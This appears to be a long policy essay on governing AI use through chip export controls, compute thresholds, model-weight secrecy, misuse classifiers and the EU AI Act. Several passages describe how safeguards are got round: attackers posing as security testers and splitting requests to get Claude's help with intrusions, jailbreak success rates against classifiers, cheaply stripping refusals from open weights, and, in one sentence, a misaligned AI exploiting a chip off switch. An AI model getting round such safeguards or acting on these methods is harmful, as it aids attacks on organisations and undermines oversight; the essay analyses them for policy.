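The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exporters track where their advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible methods: inspecting facilities, having companies vouch for their chips, and having the chips respond to a signal.

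The last method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, the reply can arrive after about 3 milliseconds. From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, it would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Each chip would also have to sign its reply with a secret key, because otherwise another computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply for it.

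The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm this. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software.

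In early December the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed tougher restrictions for the first time. Faisal describes his support as the last approval the three measures needed to join the defence bill, which Congress still has to pass.

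Making a chip report its location changes the product only slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues would go further and have chips disable themselves if moved to a forbidden country. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, might exploit a remote off switch to shut down computers that people depend on. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, a mechanism that gives the government control may also give it to an intruder.

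### How long a compute threshold keeps its meaning

Governments also use compute to decide which models need scrutiny. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act also sets a compute threshold.

An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that it achieves 30 per cent of this in practice. At that rate, about 43,000 H100s would take three months to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Few organisations have that many chips, so the threshold affects only large companies.

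However, the amount of compute needed for any particular ability falls as developers improve their algorithms. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes *C*₀ operations to train today, and that the requirement falls by a factor of *k* each year. After *t* years it will take:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *k*ᵗ

A threshold of *T* operations stops catching this ability when *C*(*t*) falls to *T*. Solving for *t* gives:

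*t* = log(*C*₀ / *T*) / log *k*

| Yearly factor *k* | Years until a run that is now 10 times the threshold falls below it | Years for a run that is now 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That makes the annual factor *k* nearly 3, though it may be higher now. A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but with *k* = 3 the threshold would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, to the amount of compute that about 530 H100s could supply in three months. Far more companies and universities can afford that, so the rule would burden many more people who have no interest in doing anything dangerous.

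This factor differs from a better-known one, Epoch AI's estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That cost also falls when chips get cheaper or companies serve smaller models. Using 13 in the formula would suggest that a tenfold margin lasts 11 months, while the figure based on training compute alone gives about two years. Limits on the number of chips do erode faster than limits on operations, because newer chips also perform more operations than older ones.

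Sastry and colleagues think that controls on compute can still work for the most capable models despite this erosion, because those models will still need enormous amounts of it. If the main danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead, regulators can keep watching the few companies with the most chips. But controls on compute can only delay the spread of an ability that remains dangerous however many people have it, such as designing a pathogen. The delay may still be worthwhile if people use it to prepare vaccines or fix vulnerable software.

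Some dangerous models may need little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations, under a thousandth of Biden's main threshold. His order therefore set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### Thinking longer and training in several places

Training thresholds also miss abilities that a model gains from using more computing after training. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so the same model can solve harder problems if its operator provides more computing. This inference-time computing can improve results without a new training run to report.

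Controls on chips still limit how widely someone can use a model in this way. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, and running the model takes about two. A 10,000-token answer from a model with 300 billion weights therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly one 17-billionth of a training run at the 10²⁶ threshold. A government needs a great many chips to read all its citizens' messages every day, but a criminal who wants one answer needs hardly any. A shortage of chips would therefore restrict mass surveillance much more than it would restrict a small group of terrorists.

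Developers may also learn to split a training run between several sites. Chips normally exchange data constantly during training, so they need to be close together and linked by very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of a model for a while before the sites combine their results. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. The run showed that the method can work, but it took only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold, so it is unclear whether the method works for the largest models. If it does, inspectors will have to add up the computing done at many ordinary-looking data centres instead of watching one huge one.

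### When better inspection means better spying

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, partly because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that talks on AI could fail in a similar way, and that better technology might make agreement harder.

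Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance. To check the declarations, inspectors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could reveal how fast the inspected country can gather compute in an emergency, or which data centres work for its intelligence agencies.

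AI would make inspectors better at detecting a secret training run, but also at learning other things, such as when a rival laboratory will finish its next model. They might work this out by combining routine usage records with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. The inspected country also has to worry about what future AI systems could extract from the same records, so it may hand over less, leaving the other side less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the deal can then demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

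Others are more optimistic. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a data centre and report only whether it had found a violation. Unlike a human inspector's memory, the AI's records could be deleted. Sastry and colleagues hope that cryptography will let a chip's owner prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it.

In response to the cryptographic proposal, Daley argues that a proof can limit what it reveals by itself, but not what a spy agency can infer by combining it with other information. He wants an inspected country to be able to check exactly what information left its data centres, and he admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. An AI inspector would also require both countries to trust whoever built it, and China and the United States each have little reason to trust an inspector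 built by the other.

Daley's account of the 1963 talks supports part of his argument, since fear of spying and disputes over uncertainty did obstruct a ban. No AI agreement exists to test the rest, including the claim that better analysis could leave both sides worse off. The argument also depends on the countries wanting an agreement. A government that expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage may refuse inspection even if inspection would leak nothing.

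### What the nuclear comparison can teach

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison has three uses that don't require the two technologies to be very similar, although critics often say they are too different for such lessons to apply.

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rival countries may behave. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt Mutual Assured Destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country holds back from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. The comparison also warns that countries may reject controls that seem to favour a rival. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology,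 partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Nuclear history also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

The warning about the Baruch Plan also applies to *Chips for Peace*, because American allies control the supply of chips and other countries may see the proposal as a way to keep them behind. *Chips for Peace* tries to meet this objection by proposing to share the benefits with them. One study in the review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw an advantage in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI.

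The comparison is much weaker as evidence that a particular policy will work. A precedent can make a proposal respectable without making it practical, and the Baruch Plan failed. Hatz also included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so her review can't show whether encryption or chemicals would be a better guide. Chips do resemble nuclear material when it comes to who can obtain the means to build a powerful system, but they are closer to ordinary computers in what people then do with them.

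### Chip controls on the four conditions

Chip controls clearly meet condition (a), that someone other than the safety engineers sets the rules on use. In the United States, Congress and the Commerce Department decide who may buy advanced chips, and AI safety researchers have no part in enforcing the decision.

Advanced chips only partly meet condition (b), that the rules don't require a redesign. The government can refuse an export licence without requiring any change to the chip, but Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit the export limits. Location tracking would need new software, and limits on what a chip may compute would need much more. The AI models don't have to change, which is an advantage over training each model to refuse requests.

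Legitimate use, the subject of condition (d), has survived in the United States and allied countries. In China, the controls restrict cancer researchers as much as weapons designers, and if the government has to ration chips, it may well supply the weapons designers first.

It is unknown whether misuse has fallen, as condition (c) requires. Under the American rules, the violation is a chip being in the wrong country, and the number of such chips is uncertain by a factor of five. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many harmful projects the chip shortage has prevented, in China or elsewhere. A company that buys its chips legally can use them for surveillance or cyberattacks without breaking any export rule, and it can publish a trained model for use by people who have never owned an advanced chip.

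## Model weights as a control point for AI

A leading AI model is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy, so control over its use depends mostly on whether the developer keeps the weights secret. The developer is a chokepoint while the weights are secret, because everyone else has to use the model through the developer, but nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

### Accounts, monitoring and bans

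Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models to themselves. A customer sends a request over the internet, the developer runs the model in a data centre, and only the answer comes back. This gives the developer several ways to control use:

- **Verification.** It can ask for a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity, and keep its riskiest features for customers it has vetted, such as security firms.
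- **Monitoring.** Software scans requests and answers for signs of misuse, and staff examine the accounts it flags.
- **Limits.** The developer can cap how much a customer uses the model, or offer most customers a weaker one.
- **Bans.** It can close an account at once.

An AI developer can monitor a customer's use of its model for as long as that use continues, whereas a DNA supplier can check the order and the customer but cannot see how the DNA is used after shipping it.

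In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it believed was working for the Chinese government was using its model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and had split the job into small requests that looked innocent. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed the accounts it found and warned the victims. By then the attackers had got into a few of their targets.

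Claude's training to refuse attackers' requests failed because security firms make the same requests, and Claude couldn't check who was asking. Monitoring worked better because Anthropic's staff could look at the whole pattern of requests, but it caught the attackers late. A banned customer can also come back under another name.

### The order to cut off foreign users

In June 2026 the US government used this chokepoint. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to them within days, after officials had reportedly found ways past the safeguards. The order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals. The company disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign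 access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). It may have cut off Americans too because it could not tell a customer's nationality from an email address and card number.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic had worked with regulators to strengthen its safety systems and had added a new filter against exploit attempts. Anthropic then gradually restored access.

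No government could withdraw encryption software from the whole world in a few days. But the order was crude, because every honest customer lost the models too. Governing use also wasn't separate from safety in this episode, since officials decided who could use the models but Anthropic's engineers had to build the new filter.

### Misuse filters and who sets the rules

Developers block harmful requests mainly by training the model to refuse them and by adding *classifiers*, smaller AI models that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's version on 10,000 attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

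When most customers are honest, even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose customers send 100 million requests a day and 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of the rest will stop 950 harmful requests and about 400,000 harmless ones, so about one in 420 blocked requests will be harmful. A stricter setting would stop more attackers, but also more vaccine researchers and security testers.

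Whoever chooses a filter's setting governs how the model is used. At AI companies, this is usually the safety staff, who also build the filter, test it and judge when it is good enough.

The results can determine whether a model is released. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

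Nuclear engineers can leave most of the work of stopping a reactor's owner from making a bomb to inspectors. Anthropic's own engineers have to work out how to prevent misuse of a model before the company releases it, because no outside body reads its customers' requests and few officials know enough about its models to build a filter for them.

A law could move some of these decisions elsewhere. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. If Congress also decided which uses to forbid, that would meet condition (a) but not (b), because engineers would still need to build each rule into the product and keep adjusting it as users found ways around it.

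### What Anthropic knew about a strike in Iran

Filters and bans also depend on the developer being able to see what customers do. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. Pamuk and Singh (2026) report in *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault* that an initial internal US military investigation found that American forces were probably responsible. By late June the Pentagon had not acknowledged any preliminary findings.

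The Pentagon's targeting platform ran Claude. In June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school in Iran (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that this use didn't violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

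Claude may have had nothing to do with the mistake. But Amodei's remark suggests that a developer can have a policy on military use and still not know what happened in the case where it matters most. If a customer runs a model on a classified network, the developer's staff can't read the requests, so they have to trust the customer's account of who made each decision and how carefully. According to Stan, the military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This doesn't prove that anyone rushed, since many officers can review targets at the same time, but it leaves some doubt about how meaningful the human decisions were.

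Ordinary business customers can create a similar gap. A company that builds Claude or ChatGPT into its own product may pass on requests without saying who wrote them or what the answers are for. The developer can see a request for a list of people who attended a protest, but can't easily tell whether it came from a historian or a secret police officer.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Someone who steals the weights can get around all these controls. The classifiers run separately on the developer's servers, so the thief gets the model without them. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer may not notice the theft, because copying the weights leaves the original file in place.

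Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's security, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown flaws in software. They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
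| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or dishonest employee | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

A company can start by protecting the weights as it would other secrets: keeping fewer copies, giving fewer employees access and paying outsiders to try to break in. Stopping a top-priority operation by a major power is much harder, because its agents may tamper with hardware before the company buys it or recruit someone with legitimate access. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach SL5 and that companies would need help from government security agencies to do so.

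Because model weights are large files, limiting how fast data can leave a company's servers gives the company more time to notice a theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to set such limits on the systems that hold its weights. Copying a file as large as Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, would take a little over four hours at 100 megabytes a second and 18 days at 1 megabyte a second. The limit can't be too low, because the servers still have to send answers to customers.

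A company can also lose control of its weights by sharing them with too many people. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company did so mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic evidently wants better security before it has more valuable weights to protect. Amodei, its CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that include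 alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In a method called *distillation*, the competitor asks the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Collecting these answers is much cheaper than paying experts to write worked examples.

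In 2023 a Stanford team paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, and used them to teach a small LLaMA model to follow instructions. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained this way picked up the original's confident style but much less of its knowledge. This kind of training, called distillation, can transfer more when the examples include detailed reasoning. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that smaller models became much better at mathematics after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model.

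In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Developers can look for many accounts asking similar questions. They could also check new customers more strictly, but that would inconvenience honest ones.

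In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees make a broader accusation, that much of China's apparent progress depends on copying (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers harvesting answers from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The harvesting seems well established, but how much of the progress it explains is harder to measure. Chinese companies have also published their own useful training methods, and distillation still requires a capable model to train and the compute to train it.

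A partial copy of a model may be enough to get around controls on its use. If a developer offers an ability only through a filter, and another company distils that ability into its own model and publishes the weights, other people can use the ability without the filter.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Open-weight models are slightly behind the best closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months on an index that combines many tests. The lag varies by ability, and models with similar test scores may not be equally useful at work.

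The House chairs argue that the United States can no longer assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. The model did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far.

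Five months isn't much less than six, and American developers have a commercial interest in warnings about Chinese rivals. But even on the older assumption of six months, restricting access to a secret model delays others by only a few months, which may be enough time to patch software but not to prepare for a new pathogen.

South Korea may have had an early example of the danger. An attacker breached several of its largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports that the chairs cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A company that publishes its weights can't cut off such an attacker by closing an account. Because criminals stole from banks by hacking long before they had AI, the breaches alone don't show how much the model helped.

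### Chinese models inside American companies

Businesses have ordinary reasons to want open weights. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The investigation also covered Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

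Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor guide to how many companies use these models. A company can also adapt a model, rename it and put it inside a product, and its customers may never learn where it came from.

The chairs compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, because Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. They worry that a model's developer may have shaped its behaviour in ways that tests don't reveal, and that the United States is becoming dependent on Chinese suppliers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could replace others more easily. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the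 investigation politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers.

Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the chairs accept. The weights also keep working if China stops publishing new ones, as it has reportedly considered doing for its most advanced models. Companies that use the weights therefore depend less on continued supply from China than the comparison with Huawei suggests, but a company that needs regular improvements could still be left without them.

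### Whether safeguards survive

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can train it further. The House chairs report that people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) had already described common safeguards as easy and inexpensive to remove.

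Klyman and Piliero cite a proposal by Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, to find an AI equivalent of the permissive action link. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. An AI equivalent would have to keep working after an attacker had copied the model and spent as long as they liked modifying it. No one has shown a method that does this reliably.

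Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better than training a model not to reveal it, because an attacker has less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering information related to biological threats from the training data of several small models. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material much better than models with standard safeguards did, but they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge that helps someone break into a program also helps a programmer fix it.

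Developers can at least test the worst case before they publish a model's weights. In August 2025 OpenAI trained versions of its larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and released the original after concluding that the modified versions fell short of its threshold for high risk. The test is sensible because it measures what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. But the company that wants to publish the model still decides whether to expose the public to the risk.

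### The case for publishing weights

The strongest reason to publish weights may be that keeping them secret gives a few companies too much control. In June a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers everywhere. A hospital that had downloaded comparable weights could have kept using them. People outside the United States have particular reason to worry about relying on services that American officials can interrupt, and people anywhere may object to a company deciding which lawful questions they can ask.

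Privacy is another reason. A doctor can run an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. A developer that monitors use to catch attackers also sees everyone else's private business, so governing use more effectively may mean more surveillance.

Researchers also need weights. With an open-weight model, they can look inside it, repeat one another's experiments and test defences without the developer's permission. Smaller companies can adapt a model cheaply instead of paying a rival for access. In 2023 the software organisation Mozilla argued for governance that would "embrace openness, transparency, and broad access", a view Vermeer includes among the main proposals for AI. Even the House chairs want an American alternative that companies can download and adapt, and don't propose to end open release.

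In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that critics should measure an open model's *marginal risk*, or the harm it adds to what people could already do with search engines and other tools. If a forger already has good software for faking photographs, for example, an open model may add little. Their review found that, for most kinds of misuse, studies hadn't shown how large that risk was.

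It is right to ask how much risk a published model adds to what is already available, but the answer changes as models improve. A model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own adds more than one that repeats what is in a library. Measuring only this marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. Each developer may point out that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published, but after ten releases the total increase can be large.

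Publication is also permanent. If people discover a dangerous ability later, the developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded. The benefits of openness favour publishing most models, but this permanence is a reason to delay publishing the few whose misuse could kill many people. Those models could still be published later if defences improve or other models overtake them.

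### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Researchers publish weights to share their work and learn from other people's. Supporters of publication compare weights with source code, which Daniel Bernstein persuaded two courts to treat as speech. On this view, requiring a licence to publish weights is censorship before publication, which US courts rarely allow.

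The opposing view is that source code differs from weights because one person writes it and another can read it. A training algorithm sets the weights, and nobody can find an argument by reading trillions of numbers. PGP's supporters could print and scan about 6,000 pages of code, while printing the weights of Kimi K3 would take about a billion pages at 3,000 characters a page. By this reasoning, weights are more like finished software, which the ruling in Bernstein's favour didn't cover.

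But people can learn from a file without reading all of it, as researchers do when they study how a model represents ideas. Some kinds of protected information also don't need a human author. Neither side has an exact precedent, because the earlier cases were about programs whose authors wrote each instruction.

Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict some of them. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against publishing it because the order was aimed at what the program did. To withstand a similar challenge, a rule on weights would need an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and couldn't restrict much more speech than that purpose required. A narrow rule on models that can build cyber weapons would be more likely to survive than a ban on all open weights.

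The US government avoided part of this dispute in its short-lived diffusion rule, which restricted exports of some advanced models' weights but exempted weights that anyone could already download.

### The hardware needed to run a published model

Use of the largest AI models is easier to control than use of encryption software, even when the weights are published, because a cheap phone can encrypt messages but can't run those models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights takes 20 chips. At eight chips per server, that means three servers.

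Few people can buy that equipment, but many can rent it. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, 24 chips would cost $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day. A criminal gang could easily afford that, though most curious teenagers could not. Someone who wants only a few answers can instead pay a company that already hosts the model.

As with chip controls, the cost of hardware therefore limits mass surveillance more than it limits a single attack, even when the model is free. This limit weakens over time as small models improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on one powerful gaming chip matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

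### Secret and published weights on the four conditions

The results depend more on whether the weights are secret than on what the model can do:

| Condition | Weights kept secret | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Someone other than the safety engineers sets the rules on use | Partly | Yes, through laws on users |
| (b) The rules don't require a redesign | Yes for bans, partly for filters, no for refusals | Yes for laws on users, no for built-in safeguards |
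| (c) Misuse falls or stays low | Unknown | Unknown |
| (d) Legitimate use survives | Mostly | Yes |

Condition (c) is hard to judge even for secret weights. Developers publish examples of misuse they have stopped, but a rise in bans may mean either more attackers or better monitoring. Attackers who switch to an open-weight model also drop out of the developer's figures, even though they haven't stopped.

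Once weights are public, governments have to rely mainly on rules about what people do. Klyman and Piliero think such rules can still help, since no separate "mode" distinguishes a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. They point to a 2015 agreement in which the United States and China pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, also targets one use of AI. An app that advertises to the public is much easier for authorities to find than a person making the same images privately with a downloaded model.

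## The EU AI Act and rules on what general-purpose AI is used for

The European Union's AI Act began as a set of rules for particular uses of AI, much as governments regulate driving. Before lawmakers finished it, they added rules for the models themselves, because general-purpose models are not made for one specific use.

### Sorting systems by intended purpose

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft law of April 2021, sorted AI systems by their *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider (usually the company that develops the system) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The draft banned a few purposes, such as social scoring by governments. It classed a longer list as high-risk, including sorting job applications and marking exams. Providers of high-risk systems would have to check their data for bias, keep records and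 make sure that a person could oversee the results. Providers of most other systems would have no new duties. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) summed up the draft as a plan to regulate high-risk "use cases".

If rules depend on what AI is used for, a company that ranks songs and a company that ranks job applicants could use the same method, and only the second would have to prove that it works fairly. A legislator can describe ranking job applicants in one sentence, just as they can describe speeding.

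The weakness of this approach is that it relies on providers to describe their own products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first large amendment to the Act, still treats a system as having a safety function only if the provider intends it to have one. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by EPD, a network of pro-democracy groups, argues that the focus on intention keeps many applications, such as tools for targeting political adverts at particular voters, out of the high-risk class. Providers' own advertising counts as evidence of what they intend, so they can't simply lie, but they can describe their products vaguely.

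### A model with no single purpose

The draft assumed that whoever builds a system knows what it is for. By 2021 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write adverts, summarise contracts and answer customers' questions. OpenAI could truthfully say that it hadn't built a hiring tool, so a small company that turned the model into one would have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems without knowing what was in the training data.

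In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, which would have exempted most of them. This exemption became harder to defend after ChatGPT appeared a year later, and the European Parliament asked for duties on the developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected to this in November 2023, arguing that the risks come from applications rather than the technology, and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

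The final law, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose AI models. Every developer must document its model, give technical information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A code of practice that the Commission approved in 2025 names four systemic risks: help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

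The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's revoked order, and about 4,300 H100 chips could reach it in three months. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that people may understand a model's full abilities only after its release. Developers know before release how much compute they used. Better algorithms will make models below the threshold more capable, but the Commission can change the threshold and can also classify a model below it as posing systemic risk.

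These duties again make it hard to separate governing a technology's use from governing its safety. A developer that has to reduce the risk of its model helping with a biological weapon is governing use, and its safety engineers will do most of that work.

### One model and three companies

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A software firm uses it to build a product that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain buys the product. Each company has different duties:

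| Company | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Document and test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights | Since August 2025 for new models, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Software firm | Manage risks, check data for bias, build in logs and human oversight, register the product | From December 2027 |
| Supermarket | Follow the instructions, have a trained person oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months, tell applicants | From December 2027 |

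Now suppose that instead of buying the product, a manager at the supermarket pastes 200 job applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider, so the supermarket takes on the software firm's duties as well as its own. Putting the responsibility on whoever chose the use is fair, but the supermarket has no practical way to check the model's training data, and the manager may never have heard of Article 25. The chatbot's developer has to help by providing information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do with a sentence in its terms.

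The bigger difficulty is that nobody outside the office can see what the manager did. The rejected applicants don't know that a chatbot read their applications, so they can't complain about it.

New York City has had a narrower rule of this kind since July 2023. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to fall under the law, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it, and an inspector would have the same difficulty.

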